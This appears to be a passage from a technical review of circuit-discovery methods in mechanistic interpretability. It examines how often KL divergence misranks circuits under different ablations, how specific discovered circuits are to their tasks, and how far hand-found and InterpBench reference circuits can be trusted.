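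Geng and colleagues ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and an edge version of Subnetwork Probing with 30 random seeds per task, and made every circuit the same size as the reference. A pair of circuits from the same method and task is misranked if the one with the better KL divergence has the lower Q. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs.

| Method | Hand-found tasks: resampling | Mean | Zero | InterpBench: resampling | Mean | Zero |
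|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 29.5 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 | 8.4 | 25.6 | 51.9 |
| Subnetwork Probing | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 | 16.2 | 15.4 | 38.9 |

On seven of the ten InterpBench tasks, EAP-IG's circuits average 100% agreement with the model, which leaves almost no pairs for KL divergence to misrank. EAP-IG's low rates on InterpBench therefore don't mean that KL divergence is better at judging its circuits.

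On the hand-found tasks, about 15% of pairs tie on Q and can't be misranked, so choosing at random would misrank about 42% of all pairs. Over the four methods combined, KL divergence misranked 18% of pairs with resampling, 28% with mean ablation and 41%, hardly better than chance, with zero ablation.

#### How serious the errors are

Q uses resampling, so the results for mean and zero ablation compare faithfulness under one kind of ablation with behaviour under another. Miller and colleagues had already shown that faithfulness scores can vary widely with the kind of ablation, and Q might have favoured different circuits if it had used zero ablation. The resampling results are therefore the fairest test of faithfulness, and most of the errors in them are small.

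On the tasks whose reference circuits were found by hand, the median loss from choosing the wrong circuit was 0.67 percentage points. For most of these tasks, Q is computed from 300 answers, so this loss amounts to two answers, and another set of test prompts could easily reverse it. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs involved a loss of five points or more, under 1% of all pairs compared. With zero ablation, 506 pairs involved a loss that large, or nearly 10%.

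The errors also occur in circuits made without any search. Geng and colleagues made such circuits by replacing between one part and three quarters of a reference circuit with randomly chosen parts from outside it. With resampling, KL divergence misranked about 6% of pairs on the tasks with hand-found circuits, and again fewer than 1% of pairs involved a loss of at least five points.

Zero ablation did much worse here too, even when one of the circuits was correct by construction. In one InterpBench model, the altered circuit had a better KL divergence score than the known one in 72% of comparisons. In those cases, the altered circuit's answers matched the model's 61 percentage points less often than the known circuit's did.

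#### Why the scores disagree

KL divergence and agreement on answers sometimes measure different things. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 52% and "John" 48%. One circuit gives 48% and 52%, so it picks the wrong name, but its KL divergence is only 0.003. Another gives 90% and 10%, so it picks the right name with a KL divergence of 0.47. The first circuit scores better on KL divergence and the second on Q, but the first is arguably better for explaining the model. Some of the pairs counted as misranked may be like this.

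Geng and colleagues propose another cause, which they call context distortion. Components inside a circuit still receive input from outside it, and ablation changes that input. A circuit can score well because it happens to work with the replacement values, rather than because it contains the right parts.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the loss was at least 0.5 points and the error also appeared on the test prompts. They then restored the normal values of some ablated edges in both circuits and measured KL divergence again. For each pair, they tried up to 50 sets of edges on the validation prompts and counted a success only if the same set also corrected the ranking on the test prompts. They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 of them, they only needed to restore edges at about 5% of the places where ablated edges enter a component, typically a single place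 with 17 edges.

The experiment shows that a small part of the surroundings can determine which circuit looks more faithful. It is weaker evidence that normal inputs make the ranking more accurate. With up to 50 attempts per pair, some set of edges may reverse almost any close ranking, including a correct one. Geng and colleagues ran no random controls and didn't try to turn correct rankings into wrong ones. They don't suggest restoring inputs as a new way to score circuits, since the restored values can supply information that the circuit should have computed.

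Changing the score doesn't help much either. On the tasks with hand-found circuits, using resampling, the logit difference misranked 16% of pairs and the difference in probability misranked 18%. Higher is better on both scores, so a circuit that outperforms the model can also rank above one that matches it.

#### When the reference loses

The results for EAP-IG on InterpBench are the most direct evidence on whether a circuit with a better trade-off between size and faithfulness is also closer to the true circuit. On nine of the ten tasks, EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the model more often on average than the reference circuit of the same size, and on the tenth they tied. In one model, the reference reached 97.8% agreement and EAP-IG's circuits averaged 100%. Measuring faithfulness by KL divergence with resampling almost never changed which was better. Selecting circuits by size and faithfulness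 would therefore usually mean choosing EAP-IG's circuit over the known one.

EAP-IG may still have found the right mechanism. A reference that grew from 30 edges to 587 probably contains many edges that do nothing for the task. EAP-IG's circuit could include the 30 that matter, while its other edges correct small errors. Knowing how many edges the circuits share would help settle this, but Geng and colleagues don't report it.

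A circuit can also agree closely with the model while containing few of the reference's edges. In another InterpBench model, circuits that had lost three quarters of those edges still gave the model's answer 90% of the time, but on IOI the same change reduced agreement from 99% to 48%. As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, Q tests whether a circuit behaves like the model, and a circuit can pass without containing the real mechanism.

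### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

Whether a circuit explains a particular behaviour can also be tested without a reference circuit. If it does, removing it should harm that behaviour more than others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applies this test to five models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

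For each task, the researchers scored the model's parts on each of 1,000 prompts, with EAP-IG and with RelP. They defined the task's circuit as the parts that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. They did this once with whole components and once with individual MLP neurons. The table shows how consistent the circuits were from prompt to prompt, and how much more accuracy a task lost without its own circuit than without another task's circuit.

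| Parts | Ranking method | Median share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost without the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Removing a component circuit usually lowers accuracy on its task more than removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. But with EAP-IG, removing the circuit for a different task does nearly as much damage, because the circuits are largely the same. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks share on average 56% of their combined components. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task share only 23%, so the choice of method changes the circuit more than the choice of task does.

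In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appear in all six circuits that EAP-IG found. Of these, 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads, one of which mostly attends to the start of the text, whatever the task. These components probably do general work needed for almost any task. A description of how the model adds numbers should include them, even though they don't distinguish addition from choosing a name.

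The researchers also removed only the components that one task's circuit had and another's lacked. For addition, this eliminated 95% of accuracy on that task and 25% on the others. For each of the other five tasks, it harmed unrelated tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Neuron circuits are far more specific to their tasks, but so few neurons recur across prompts that the circuit describes little of what the model does on any one prompt. Removing the neuron circuit for IOI didn't change accuracy on IOI.

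Part of the problem with components may come from the ablation method. EAP-IG selects components by how they respond to a change in the prompt, but zero ablation also deletes everything the original and changed prompts have in common. Zeroing whole MLP blocks could damage performance on any task. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions, though, so zero ablation isn't the whole explanation. Counterfactual ablation would match the selection method more closely.

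A faithfulness curve would not show any of this. A circuit of general-purpose parts can be faithful, and removing it can destroy performance, even if we learn little from it about the task it is supposed to explain.

### How far to trust the references

Circuits found by hand can be wrong or incomplete. The docstring reference circuit failed on its own task in the ACDC comparison. It also does badly in Geng and colleagues' tests, matching the full model's answers only 34% of the time. Circuits of the same size from ACDC and Subnetwork Probing average 36% and 37%.

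This objection doesn't undermine the main result on misranking, because Q compares each circuit with the model, not with the reference. But the reference still sets the size, and 24 edges seem to be too few for the docstring task. Nearly a third of the misranked pairs on the hand-found tasks with resampling come from that task, and in those pairs KL divergence usually ranks two circuits that both fail.

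InterpBench avoids human error but still needs a convention about what counts as part of the circuit. The same model's reference circuit has 30 or 587 edges, depending on whether it includes every outgoing connection. That choice changes precision, recall and the size at which to compare methods.

The larger worry is that specially trained models may be too unlike ordinary ones. The largest test model in the graph-learning study has 1,520 edges, compared with 32,491 in GPT-2 small, and none of the study's test models has the normalisation layers that ordinary transformers use. InterpBench is also less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues left out 48 of its models because their circuits were identical to those of eight others.

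With resampling, misranking is more common on the hand-found tasks (18% of pairs) than on InterpBench (9%). Some of that gap comes from ties, which are frequent on InterpBench. Among pairs that don't tie, the rates are about 21% and 14%. The tasks and circuits also differ, so we can't attribute the remaining gap to the artificial training alone.

That training probably removes one of the main difficulties of circuit discovery. It penalises every effect from components outside the intended circuit, so duplicates like the backup heads in GPT-2 small are unlikely to form. A method that recovers InterpBench circuits well could therefore still miss half of a redundant mechanism in an ordinary model.
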